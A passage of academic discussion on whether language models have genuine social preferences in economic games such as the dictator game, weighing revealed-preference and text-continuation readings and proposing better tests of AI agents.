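Whether these models have social preferences depends partly on what "preference" means. Economists need only a ranking of outcomes that describes someone's choices, so a model can have a preference in this sense without feeling anything. The ranking should still hold when the situation changes. The estimates of Abels and colleagues partly meet this requirement, because they predict choices in games they were not fitted to.

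On the other reading, the models continue a familiar kind of text. Descriptions of the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma are common in their training data, often together with people's answers or the theoretical solution. A model could split money evenly in one game and defect in another because those are the usual choices in such texts. This would explain why generosity in a simple test can vanish in a longer game, and why a change of wording can remove favoritism.

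Inconsistency alone doesn't decide between the two readings, since people are inconsistent too. Most participants in List's dictator game stopped giving once they could also take, which doesn't show that they had no preferences. But the human participants gave up money they could have spent. A language model can't spend its points, so even when Chen let agents keep some, any loss existed only in the prompt. Choices in these games are therefore weaker evidence of a model's values than of a person's.

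New games with unfamiliar stories but the same payoffs would help separate the readings, because a model could not rely on a remembered answer. A motive added by fine-tuning should pass the same test. Someone who gives an agent control of a real budget only needs to know how it behaves with that budget and those partners, since the money goes to the same people on either reading. A dictator game score is a poor substitute for testing the agent in that setting.
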